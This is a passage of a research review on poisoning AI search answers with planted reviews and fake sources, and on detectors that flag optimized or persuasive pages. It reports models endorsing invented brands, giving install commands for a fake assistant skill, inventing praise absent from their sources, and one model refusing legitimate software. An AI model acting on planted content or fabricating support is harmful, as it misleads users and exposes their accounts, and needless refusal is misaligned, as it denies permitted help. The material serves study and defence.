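Many researchers promote an invented product, which keeps the baseline endorsement rate close to zero, but their results may not apply to a brand that is already in the model's training data.

### FORGE: genuine reviews with the name changed

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) built a test called FORGE that covers 225 kinds of product and service, from phones to restaurants in Shenzhen. For each kind, they searched the web in Chinese and saved the first ten usable pages. In the top three pages, they replaced the main brand with an invented one and left the address, rank and surrounding text unchanged. For example, a detailed review of a real screen protector kept its details but now described a product that did not exist. Twelve models then read the ten pages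 and recommended five products.

Luo and Chen counted a model as fooled if its final answer mentioned the invented brand. They then checked how often these mentions were endorsements. Of 1,154 fooled answers, 99.0% put the brand in the numbered list of recommendations. They also searched for warning phrases and found ten more doubtful cases. They inspected eight of these, and all eight were favourable to the brand.

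In 275 baseline tests with the original pages, no model named an invented brand. Another 1,680 baseline tests with no pages produced five apparent matches. Four of these occurred because the two characters of one invented name also appear together in ordinary Chinese sentences.

With three altered pages, the models were fooled in 42.7% of cases on average, ranging from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for a small reasoning model from Mistral. These rates overstate the problem, because the user asked for five products and the ten pages featured only about seven to nine different leading brands. A model choosing among those brands at random would often have included the invented one. The share of answers that put the invented brand first is a stricter measure. It averaged 24% and ranged from 5% to 53%.

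Each model answered each question only once, with its settings fixed to reduce random variation. Luo and Chen reran two models on a third of the products with different wording or with random variation switched on. The rates moved by up to 8 points, so small gaps between models in the ranking mean little.

### Page rank and the number of planted pages

The title of the paper holds for some models, provided that the one page comes first. Luo and Chen tested single altered pages on six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 45 digital products. When the altered page was first, the models were fooled in 2% to 27% of cases. When it was anywhere from second to tenth, the average fell to between 1% and 4%. Adding more pages had a large effect:

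| Altered pages out of ten | Least vulnerable model | Average of six models | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 7% | 25% | 49% |
| 3 | 16% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 27% | 50% | 78% |
| 10 | 44% | 78% | 100% |

Even with the invented brand in all ten pages, one model left it out of more than half its answers.

The top-ranked page is also often one that outsiders can add content to. In the saved search results, the top page was user-generated content (UGC) in 52.4% of searches, about twice the share at any other rank.

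Other tests found that search rank hardly mattered. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, research agents adopted a false conclusion 66.2% of the time when the misleading documents were at the front of the search results and 64.5% when they were at the back. Timing mattered more. Agents adopted the false conclusion 40.5% of the time when they saw a misleading document before starting their research, and much more often when they saw it just before writing their report.

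The type of planted text may explain the disagreement. The altered page in FORGE was an ordinary buying guide competing with nine others for five places, while the misleading documents given to the research agents were written to answer the question. So an investigator shouldn't dismiss a planted page just because it ranked eighth, especially if it answers the user's question directly.

### Prior product knowledge as protection

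The average fooled rate varied widely by product category. It was 81.7% for restaurants, about 60% for personal services and supplements, and 22.8% for phones and computers. To find out why, Luo and Chen asked the six open-weight models for recommendations without giving them any pages. They measured how much the models' brand lists overlapped, as a proxy for the strength of the models' existing knowledge of each market. Categories with more overlap tended to have lower fooled rates (correlation −0.65).

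A model that has learned from thousands of pages that Apple and Huawei make phones has good alternatives to an unknown name, but it knows much less about barbecue restaurants in Shenzhen. However, the correlation comes from only 15 categories, and the well-known markets also had fewer brands in their search results. Luo and Chen found that, for individual models, the number of brands in the pages predicted the fooled rate better than anything else they tried, so it may account for part of the apparent protection.

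A comparison of three ways of planting content, run on a third of the products, also suggests that models are harder to fool when a page names real brands they recognise. Replacing the brand name fooled the models 38% of the time. Adding a promotional paragraph but leaving the real brands in place fooled them 25% of the time, and replacing the whole page with an invented review fooled them 78% of the time. However, the added paragraph also mentioned the invented brand fewer times, which may partly explain its lower rate, and it worked better than changing the name for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

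This matters to buyers because they most need advice about local services and unfamiliar products, where models have the least knowledge of their own.

### Invented social proof

Fooled models often added praise of their own. Langyu, an invented screen-protector brand, appeared in only three pages, where its name had replaced another. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that technical communities frequently recommended it and that tests had shown it could survive repeated drops. DeepSeek V4 Pro called it the king of value and reputation. None of these claims appeared in the altered pages. Depending on the model, fooled answers contained 1.5 to 11 times as many phrases like these as answers that left the invented brand out.

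A claim that appears in an answer but not in the retrieved pages may come from a missing page or from training data. These examples show that the model can also invent a claim to justify a recommendation. Running the question several times helps distinguish these cases, because an invented detail is more likely to change between runs than a copied one.

Luo and Chen turned off the reasoning step before answers in two open-weight models, and both models were fooled less often. The fooled rate fell from 56.9% to 38.7% in one and from 80.4% to 71.6% in the other. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the rates with reasoning on were 11 and 7 percentage points higher than the same models' rates in the main test.

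When a model flagged the invented brand as fake and rejected it, its reasoning was typically about six times as long as when it accepted the brand. This doesn't show that making a model reason longer would help it resist planted content, because a model that has already flagged a brand has more to reason about.

### Four defences and what they cost

Luo and Chen then tried four defences against the three altered pages.

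| Defence | Effect on the invented brand | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to distrust unfamiliar brands without independent support | Fooled rate rose from 43% to 53% | More false recommendations |
| Keep only brands the model would name without any pages | Removed in 95% of cases | Lost 68% of real recommendations |
| Keep only brands found in at least four of the ten pages | Removed in 90% of cases | Lost 63% of real recommendations |
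| Put editorial pages first, shops next and UGC last | Fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1% | No recommendations discarded, but some new errors |

The warning harmed the commercial models most. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 40% to 84%. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning drew the models' attention to a name they would otherwise have ignored. A simpler explanation is that the invented brand had more apparent support than many real ones. It appeared in three pages, while about half of the real brands that the models recommended appeared in fewer than three. A model that followed the instruction literally would have had a reason to keep the invented brand and drop those real ones.

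The four-page rule worked because the researchers had altered exactly three pages, so a seller who planted a fourth page would get past it. A three-page threshold removed the invented brand only 2% of the time and still lost 49% of the real recommendations.

Reordering the pages was the only defence that helped without losing good answers. It corrected 219 answers that had endorsed planted content but caused 106 new ones, because some altered pages were editorial or commercial and so moved up in the order. The test covered only the six open-weight models.

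### SearchGEO: fabricated sources among real results

FORGE gives every model a fixed set of pages. In SearchGEO, which produced the fake-institution results above, Chen and colleagues let the models run their own searches. The first search on each of the 44 questions always returned the planted results, but later searches on other points could return clean ones.

The researchers tested six methods: hidden instructions, hidden facts, three kinds of visible fake source (one institution, separate endorsements and a citation chain), and putting the claim only in the short preview shown in search results. Together with a run of each question without planted content, these came to 308 runs per model.

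Another model judged whether each answer endorsed the product. A recommendation still counted as an endorsement if it came with a general caution such as "consult a professional". The judge flagged one endorsement in 572 clean runs, which the researchers checked by hand and found to be a mistake.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed nothing in 264 attacked runs, GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the product twice, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of runs. The average for all the models was 13.4%. That average depends heavily on the choice of methods, since hiding text or changing the preview almost never worked. For the three methods with visible fake sources, the average was

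$$\frac{14.2 + 24.8 + 37.2}{3} = 25.4\%$$

The citation chain's success rate also varied by subject, from 65.7% of runs about consumer technology to 42.0% about law, 23.1% about health and 18.2% about finance.

Gemini 3 Flash, the only model in that part of the study, endorsed the planted content 39% of the time with one apparently independent source, 55% with two and 77% with three. With three sources, placing them at the top, middle or bottom of the results made no significant difference.

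The models that resisted best did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes pointed out that some results looked coordinated and used the others to answer. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average and seems to have relied on what it already knew. Searching more did not always prevent endorsement, since DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.90 times on average and still endorsed the product in 9.1% of runs.

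The software around a model can also change the result. The researchers ran three of the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. With the fake institution, the endorsement rate fell for two of them but rose from 27.3% to 59.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Testing a model on its own may therefore be a poor way to predict how a product built on it will behave.

### Attacks that fail but still shift the answer

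A planted source can influence an answer without getting its product recommended. To measure this, Chen and colleagues had the judge give each answer a shift score, from 0 if it matched a reference answer to 1 if it fully adopted the seller's claim. They then subtracted the score of the same model's clean answer:

$$\Delta = \text{shift}_{\text{planted}} - \text{shift}_{\text{clean}}$$

Without the subtraction, 38 of the 572 clean answers would have looked manipulated because they scored 0.5 or more. Most of these were in health, where the reference answers were more cautious than current medical guidelines.

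Of the runs in which the citation chain failed to win an endorsement, 15.0% still shifted by at least 0.3. Some of these shifts are ordinary variation between runs. Hidden instructions almost never worked, so the 2.5% of their failed runs that shifted as much roughly indicate how often this happens by chance. The citation chain probably influenced most of the rest.

Asking a model to check its own answer doesn't solve the problem. In the consumer technology tests, models gave their own manipulated answers an average credibility score of 0.609 out of 1. A separate model with no information about the attack scored the same answers 0.297.

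### The same model in different tests

Four models took part in both studies, and their results differ a great deal.

| Model | FORGE, name changed, Chinese | FORGE, name changed, English | FORGE, whole reviews invented, Chinese | SearchGEO, all six methods, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 60% | 56% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 87% | 99% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 50% | 85% | 9% |
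| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 47% | 24% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the least vulnerable of 12 models in FORGE's main test and the most vulnerable of 13 in SearchGEO. Language may explain part of the difference. The model did much worse when Luo and Chen repeated their test in English, though the English version covered only 30 questions in three categories.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented product half the time in FORGE's main test and never in SearchGEO. It seems to recognise promotional writing well, but a genuine review with a changed name doesn't contain any. It recommended the product less often when FORGE's reviews were wholly invented, which fits this explanation.

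A single vulnerability score for a model is therefore of little use without the language, subject and kind of planted content used in the test. Both studies used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so their rankings are also a poor guide to the models people use now. An investigator would do better to repeat the test on the product being investigated.

### When an endorsement becomes an install command

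Assistants such as OpenClaw can install "skills", add-ons for tasks like booking travel or running payroll. If a model recommends a fake skill, the user or the assistant may install it and give a stranger's code access to accounts and files. Chen and colleagues tested this with ten questions about high-stakes OpenClaw tasks and three planted sources that agreed on an invented skill.

GPT-5.4-mini, which had endorsed only two invented products in the main test, accepted the fake skill all ten times and gave the exact command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it every time.

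The clean runs make Claude's result look less impressive. With genuine search results, it gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill was legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time. Without clean runs, the test would have given Claude a perfect score and would not have shown that it also rejected real software.

The researchers repeated the attack on OpenClaw and two other skill systems, with six tasks for each. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of the 18 fake skills, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none. GPT-5.4-mini's result is consistent with the idea that it may resist fake products mainly because it already knows the real ones, since skills are new and it has few established names to prefer. The samples are small, but a difference of 17 to 0 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

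### When rivals plant content too

These experiments each had one manipulator, but in a real market, a successful campaign gives competitors a reason to run their own. Nestaas and colleagues tested this kind of competition on Bing Copilot and Perplexity by adding hidden instructions to progressively more of four competing product pages. The result was a prisoner's dilemma: a seller generally did better by adding instructions, but as more sellers did so, all of them were recommended less often than if none had.

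In this hypothetical example with two sellers, the numbers are the percentage of answers that recommend each seller's band. An answer can recommend both.

| | Rival stays honest | Rival plants content |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn stays honest | Tarn 60, rival 60 | Tarn 30, rival 75 |
| Tarn plants content | Tarn 75, rival 30 | Tarn 40, rival 40 |

If the rival stays honest, Tarn can go from 60 to 75 points by planting content. If the rival plants content, Tarn can still go from 30 to 40 by planting too. Planting is therefore the better choice either way, and the same reasoning applies to the rival, so both end up at 40 when they could have had 60 by staying honest. If planting carried an average penalty equivalent to more than 15 points, honesty would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

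Both firms can lose because a model can decline to recommend either. In the experiment, Claude 3 Opus often refused to make any recommendation when given several conflicting instructions. Attacks could also hurt a rival directly. Copilot always recommended both of two similar fictitious cameras when neither page contained an attack. When one page did, Copilot recommended the attacker's camera 2.5 times as often as the other.

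The systems date from 2024, and Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem. The attacks were also mostly instructions, which newer models tend to ignore. Neither FORGE nor SearchGEO made two planted products compete, so these studies don't show whether rival campaigns of false reviews would lead to refusals or just divide the recommendations between the sellers.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of honest edits to product descriptions and web pages, and measured how many places each edit moved a product or page up in a model's answer. The most effective edit, putting a summary at the top of the page, raised retail products by an average of 0.36 places when one seller used it, although 61.0% of the products didn't move and 12.8% fell. Putting a product first among the documents the model read raised it by 2.77 places.

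The benefit of the edits shrank steadily as more of the ten sellers used them and approached zero when all of them did. This is largely arithmetic. If a model ranks ten products, their places always add up to 55, so one product can move up only if others move down:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(\text{old place}_i - \text{new place}_i\right) = 0$$

An agency's success with its first client is therefore a poor predictor of its results for a twentieth client in the same market. The clients may all keep paying anyway, because any that stopped would fall behind the others.

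Puerto and colleagues tested two models that are now old, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found no significant gain from any edit on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They didn't test deceptive edits, so their small gains don't contradict the large effects in FORGE.

### From a controlled test to live answers

FORGE and SearchGEO both start with planted content already in the search results, and getting it there is a separate obstacle. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026 by a different Chen and co-authors, found that retrieval removes much old-style search spam. If a campaign got three pages into the top three results for one question in 20, FORGE's average rate would imply a false recommendation in only

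$$0.05 \times 0.427 \approx 0.021$$

or about 2% of answers.

That finding is less reassuring about a plausible review on an established site, because such a review has little in common with old-style spam. The Fudan team's posts did reach commercial chatbots, though mostly on invented subjects with little competition.

Counts of bad answers from live products have the opposite weakness. They include the effect of retrieval, but often aren't enough to identify the cause. In a November 2026 test, Podqi found risky shops in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These figures don't show that anyone poisoned the answers, because a dishonest shop can also appear if it ranks well in ordinary search or is one of the few that claim to stock a product. The rates could also differ only because some chatbots link to shops more often than others.

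To show poisoning, an investigator would have to find the pages that led the chatbot to recommend a particular shop, establish that someone had planted false claims in them, and repeat the question without those pages.

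## Detecting a manipulated page from its text

An AI search system can cite a dozen pages in one answer, and few investigators have time to trace the history of each. Software that flagged suspicious pages by their wording would save a lot of work. Several research groups have built such detectors, but they test for different things, and their results are easy to confuse.

### Four separate questions

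A page can be machine-written, optimized for AI search, false or paid for, in almost any combination. A hospital can use a chatbot to draft an accurate leaflet about heart-rate sensors, and Tarn can pay a copywriter to invent a hospital trial without using AI. Most of the altered pages in Luo and Chen's FORGE test were genuine reviews with one brand name changed, so a detector of AI writing would have had little to detect.

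In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often chatbots cite AI-written pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract. Pangram classified 3,056 of them, about 16%, as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

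The true share is probably higher than 16%. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written test texts, but it missed 31% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI content. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 0.16/0.69, or 23%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar estimate for the wider web: about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

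AI writing is so common that finding it on a cited page is weak evidence of manipulation. Some of the pages Pangram flagged as AI-generated were on a US government archive of medical papers and a United Nations climate site. Allaham and Diakopoulos stress that AI-generated text is not necessarily poor, and they did not check whether the pages were accurate. They also looked for a disclosure of AI use on 200 of the flagged pages and found none.

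Payment is even harder to detect from a page's wording. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos et al., 2026) presents a detector for deceptive advertorials, which are advertisements that imitate news articles. It flags a page only if its structure resembles an advertorial's and independent security and reputation services also rate the domain as suspicious. The detector covers only pages that readers reach by clicking an advertisement on a news site. The researchers excluded paid articles that a news outlet publishes as its own content, which matter most here.

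The detectors in this section look for AI writing, optimization or persuasion. None of them checks whether a page's claims are true, so an investigator still has to do that.

### GEO-Flag's test of existing detectors

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tried to detect optimization separately from AI writing. For each of 400 questions about health, finance, technology and travel, they first found a page from before October 2022 that answered it. These pages predate both ChatGPT and the term GEO, so they were very probably written by people and not optimized for AI search.

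They made two additional unoptimized versions of each page. For one, a model corrected the grammar and phrasing without changing the content. For the other, a model wrote a new article from a summary of the original. Together with the originals, this gave 1,200 unoptimized texts, a third of them written entirely by AI.

The researchers then produced 2,000 optimized texts with eight families of methods. Some applied a mixture of known GEO edits, such as adding statistics and quotations. Others followed rules learned from the preferences of AI search systems, planned the text around different kinds of reader, or had a model grade and revise its own work. One family added claims of authority or instructions addressed to the model. Two "stealthy" families avoided obvious signs of optimization, and in the last, two people edited the texts by hand. The final collection had 3,200 texts. The researchers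 kept all versions for the same question together in either the training set or the test set, so a detector could not succeed by remembering the topic.

The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged pages that really are optimized) and recall (the share of optimized pages that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

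A detector that flags every text would score 0.770, because 602 of the 962 test texts were optimized. The last two columns of the table show false-positive rates, the share of honest pages that a detector wrongly flags, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. The human-origin column includes pages that a model had polished.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | Honest AI-written pages flagged | Honest pages of human origin flagged |
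|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.770 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.880 | 91% | 63% | 7% |
| Pangram | 0.876 | 92% | 81% | 4% |
| ModernBERT, ordinary training | 0.862 | 80% | 28% | 1% |
| ModernBERT, paired training | 0.944 | 92% | 12% | 1% |

The word-frequency classifier had the highest F1 of any existing method, but it flagged most of the honest AI-written pages. Pangram did too, because it is designed to detect AI writing. On today's web, either would misclassify many honest chatbot-written pages as manipulated.

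They also missed many of the texts that people had optimized by hand. Pangram caught half of them, and GPTZero, another commercial AI-text detector, caught 7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model asked to judge the pages, caught 4%. When a method made just a few changes to a page, ModernBERT, a small language model that researchers can train to sort texts, caught only 35% of the results.

### Paired training

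Chu and colleagues improved ModernBERT by training it on what an edit changes. The model gives each page a score *z*, and a higher score means the page is more likely to be optimized. For example, an original page might score −1.5, its optimized version 0.2 and its polished version −0.9. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty with three parts.

1. The model pays the usual penalty for giving a single page the wrong label.
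2. The optimized version should score at least 2 points above the original. Here it scores only 1.7 points above, so the penalty is 0.3.
3. The polished version should score the same as the original. Here it differs by 0.6, so the penalty is 0.6.

In symbols, with averages taken over all the pairs,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \max(0,\; 2 - z_{\text{optimized}} + z_{\text{original}}) + |z_{\text{polished}} - z_{\text{original}}|$$

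Both pages in a pair have the same origin and topic, so the model can't use the original's authorship to tell them apart. The polished pages also give the model examples of AI editing without optimization. The pairs are used only in training, and the finished detector reads one page at a time.

F1 rose from 0.862 to 0.944, and the gap in false-positive rates between AI-written and human-origin pages fell from 0.263 to 0.108. The remaining gap may reflect the choice of pairs, which taught the model to ignore polishing but included no honest page that AI had rewritten from scratch. Halving the weight on the polishing penalty reduced the gap to 0.025 but lowered F1 to 0.931. Chu and colleagues preferred the version with the higher F1, though the smaller gap might matter more on the live web, where AI-written pages are common.

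### Correcting the 8.90% estimate

The researchers then ran the detector on pages that Google Search had returned, or Gemini had cited, for 1,000 questions from real users. It flagged 898 of the 10,095 pages they could read, or 8.90%. The share was 8.14% for Google's pages and 9.09% for Gemini's.

The 8.90% figure is the share of pages that the detector flagged, which is not the same as the share that are optimized. The detector misses some optimized pages and flags some honest ones. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *θ* the true share, then

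$$\text{flagged share} = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts the correct flags and the second the false ones. Solving for *θ* gives a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{r - f}$$

Chu and colleagues' main test implies a recall of 91.7% (552 of 602) and a false-positive rate of 4.4% (16 of 360), which gives

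$$\theta = \frac{0.089 - 0.044}{0.917 - 0.044} \approx 0.051$$

At these rates, about 5.1% of the pages are optimized, not 8.9%. But in the paper's second test, the detector caught 250 of 281 optimized pages and wrongly flagged 3 of 281 honest ones. At those rates, the corrected share is 8.9%, because the false flags and the missed pages almost exactly cancel out.

The two tests differ mainly in who wrote the honest pages. In the second test, people had written all of them before October 2022, whereas a third of those in the main test were AI-written. The detector wrongly flagged 11.7% of the honest AI-written pages (14 of 120) but only 0.8% of those of human origin (2 of 240). Its false-positive rate on the live web therefore depends on how many honest pages are AI-written:

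| Share of honest pages that are AI-written | False-positive rate | Corrected share of optimized pages | Share of flagged pages that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 8.9% | 91% |
| 16% (Pangram's figure for cited pages) | 2.6% | 7.1% | 73% |
| 24% (the web as a whole) | 3.4% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 33% (the mix in the main test) | 4.4% | 5.1% | 53% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 32% |

Each extra percentage point in the false-positive rate lowers the estimate by about one point. If 74% of honest pages were AI-written, the detector would flag 8.9% of pages even if nobody had optimized any. The 24% row is the most realistic starting point. It implies that about 325 of the 898 flags are wrong.

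The 24% row may be slightly pessimistic because Visokay and colleagues' figure includes pages that AI had only edited, which the detector rarely flags by mistake. They also found less AI text on the best-connected sites (11.6%) than on the least connected (27.5%), and search engines tend to favour well-connected sites. The detector's error rate is itself uncertain, since 14 errors in a sample of only 120 pages is consistent with a true rate from 7% to 19%. If a quarter of honest pages are AI-written, that range alone puts the corrected share between 4.4% and 7.3%. The 95% interval that Chu and colleagues report, 8.36% to 9.47%, is much narrower because it doesn't allow for detector error.

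The correction also assumes that the detector's error rates are the same on live pages as in the test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction is inaccurate when they differ, and there is good reason to suspect that they do here. The honest pages in the main test came from, or were based on, 14 publishers such as Wikipedia, the BBC and Nature, and none was a product listing. On the live web, the detector flagged 11 of 54 Amazon pages but none of 613 Wikipedia pages. Chu and colleagues suggest that this is because sellers have more reason to optimize. But one of their examples of strong optimization is an Amazon listing for a phone plan that states its price, data allowance and coverage several times. Sellers wrote listings like that long before chatbots, and the detector had no honest ones to learn from.

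Flags were more common on recently changed pages, rising from 7.0% of those last modified in 2024 to 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. AI writing also spread quickly in that time, so some of the rise probably comes from false flags on AI-written pages. AI writing probably doesn't explain all of the 9.4-point rise, because even replacing every human-written page with an AI-written one would add only 10.8 points at the tested rates. Only a fifth of the pages had a usable date, and a modification date doesn't show when anyone optimized the page.

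Chu and colleagues also examined the links on the flagged pages and rated 69% of the links hard to verify, mostly because they led to sites with little editorial accountability. They did not examine the links on pages the detector had not flagged, so we can't tell whether optimized pages cite worse sources than others.

### What one flag is worth

An investigator usually cares about a particular page, not the whole web. The ratio of recall to the false-positive rate shows how much a flag should change one's mind. On a page that is known to be AI-written, a flag multiplies the odds of optimization by about

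$$\frac{0.917}{0.117} \approx 8$$

On a page of human origin the factor is about 110, though that number rests on only two mistakes.

Text detectors are more useful for checking pages that are already under suspicion, perhaps because of the accounts that posted them, than for searching the web at random. Suppose 6% of pages are optimized. If the detector flags an AI-written page picked at random, the chance that someone optimized it is only about a third. But if the page is one of several that praise the Tarn band in the same week, and the investigator already sees a 50% chance that it belongs to a campaign, the same flag raises that chance to about 89%.

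Even a correct flag shows only that the page has been optimized, which is legal and often honest. Chu and colleagues say their detector should support closer examination rather than automatic removal.

### Looking for persuasion

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, look for a different sign. A planted page has to give the model a reason to prefer its product, so their system checks whether the text is arguing for something. A language model scores each product listing or web page from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices:

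- appeals to authority, such as a pile of certifications and expert endorsements
- social proof, such as "everyone is switching"
- urgency, such as a claim that only three are left
- comparisons that run down competitors
- a guided story that leads the reader to a verdict

The model's instructions distinguish ordinary uses of each device from manipulative ones. For example, a plain "4.3 stars, 500 ratings" should score low on social proof.

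The system calculates a weighted average of the five scores, but in practice the highest score *m* decides. When *m* is at least 0.65, the page's overall score is at least

$$0.5 + 0.6(m - 0.65)$$

The system flags pages with an overall score of 0.55 or higher and moves them to the bottom of the ranking. A page whose strongest device scores 0.7 gets an overall score of 0.53 and isn't flagged, but one whose strongest device scores 0.8 gets 0.59 and is. Because one device usually triggers the flag, a platform can tell the seller which one it was, and the seller can appeal.

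Yu and colleagues tested the detection system on 1,152 attacks in which software added text to a product listing or web page and repeatedly revised that text to raise the listing or page's rank. One attack moved a car-engine hose from tenth place to first by adding an invented account of a customer who had tried several brands and found the rivals worse. The system detected 89.6% of the attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved their target into the top three.

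Those averages come mostly from Amazon listings, where the system caught nearly everything. On web pages, it caught only 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the reviews. The honest texts in the test were ordinary listings and short informational passages. Nobody has measured how many genuine buying guides the system would flag, though they compare products and end with a verdict, as the attacks did.

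The attacks were also much longer than honest texts, with a median of 4,444 characters compared with 1,240. A check that flagged any text over 3,437 characters caught 87% of the reasoning attacks and 80% of the reviews, with about the same false-positive rate as the full system. To test whether their system was only detecting length, the researchers shortened the attacks to normal length, which made the length check useless. The shortened attacks still tended to get higher persuasion scores than honest texts, but 172 of the 197 that succeeded scored too low to be caught. Shortening also cut the share of attacks that reached the top three from 51% to less than 20%.

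A 1.2% false-positive rate sounds small, but most listings in a real shop are honest. If 1% of listings are manipulated and the system catches 93% of them, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.93}{0.01 \times 0.93 + 0.99 \times 0.012} \approx 0.44$$

so more than half of the sellers it demotes would have done nothing wrong.

### Invented numbers and confident tone

Yu and colleagues also tested the system on the edits from the original 2023 GEO experiment. It flagged 70% of the texts with added quotations, but only 13% of those with added citations, 2.7% of those with made-up statistics and 2.1% of those with a more authoritative tone. The last two rates were close to the 1.3–2.1% it flagged after harmless changes of style, such as better grammar.

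This is a serious weakness, because unsupported figures worked well in the SIREN experiment. A false number stated plainly contains no persuasion device, so only someone who checks the number can find it. However, the 2023 edits rarely raised a product's ranking in Yu and colleagues' test, which means many of the misses did little damage there.

The people who built the system also have a commercial interest in it. The paper lists the company TopCited.ai among its authors' affiliations and says the company already uses the system.

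### Detectable, but hard to filter

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a detector can tell manipulated texts from honest ones quite well on average and still miss most of the harmful ones. This benchmark of ranking attacks is unrelated to GEO-bench, the collection of queries that Aggarwal and colleagues released with their original GEO paper. Chu and colleagues took 164 of their 400 questions from Aggarwal's collection.

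Nimase and colleagues applied 15 manipulation methods to the same 729 items, mostly product descriptions, and had a model rank each item against up to nine others. They measured the places each item gained as a fraction of the maximum possible, so 0.125 in a list of ten is a little over one place. A second model then judged whether each description contained material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer.

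They first calculated how often the judge gave a manipulated description a higher score than an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They then set a cutoff at which the judge flagged 6% of the honest descriptions, replaced every flagged edit with the original text, and measured how much of the gain remained.

| Method | Gain in rank | Judge's score (0.5 = guessing) | Edits flagged | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after judge and keyword filter |
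|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimized string (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trial and error on the live ranking, Llama writing | 0.179 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Trial and error on the live ranking, Qwen writing | 0.177 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 0.91 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.98 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
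| Added statistics | 0.090 | 0.96 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.72 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |

The judge scored the combined rewrite higher than an honest description 91% of the time. But a platform has to pick one cutoff, and at a tolerable false-positive rate the judge caught only 31% of these rewrites. Most of the ones it caught had not moved their product to first place, and it missed more than 90% of those that had.

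A filter based on a simple list of promotional words, such as "best" and "top choice", caught different methods. It flagged 74% of the combined rewrites but only 19% of those with added statistics. Using both filters removed much more of the gain but also flagged about 10% of honest descriptions. Even with both filters, the authoritative rewrites kept more than half of their gain.

This judge caught most of the added statistics, which SCI-Defense almost always missed. The two studies used different models, instructions and products, and Nimase and colleagues accepted about five times as many false positives, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the result. Both systems mostly failed to detect a confident tone.

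The cutoff also doesn't carry over well from one set of products to another. When the researchers set it to flag 5% of honest descriptions in four of their five collections, it flagged 43% of the honest descriptions in the fifth. That collection had only 30 products, but a platform should still measure false positives on its own pages before it punishes anyone.

These numbers may overstate how well the judge detects manipulation, because none of the attacks was designed to evade it. The main ranking model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and old by now, so the gains are a poor guide to how the same edits would affect a current chatbot.

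### Why tests for odd wording miss fluent prose

The machine-optimized strings were the easiest to detect and among the least effective. They are also what an older method of detection, perplexity, was designed to catch. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* tokens a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

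A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20.

Software that optimizes a string picks each token for its effect on the ranking model, with little or no regard for readability, so the result tends to be a jumble that no writer would produce. In Nimase and colleagues' test, adding such strings multiplied a description's perplexity by 1.6 to 9.

A detector that averages over the whole text can miss a short string in a long page. For example, replacing ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token page with tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 20,000 raises the page's perplexity only from 20 to about 21. SCI-Defense therefore includes a check that measures perplexity ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result, which in this example would be 20,000.

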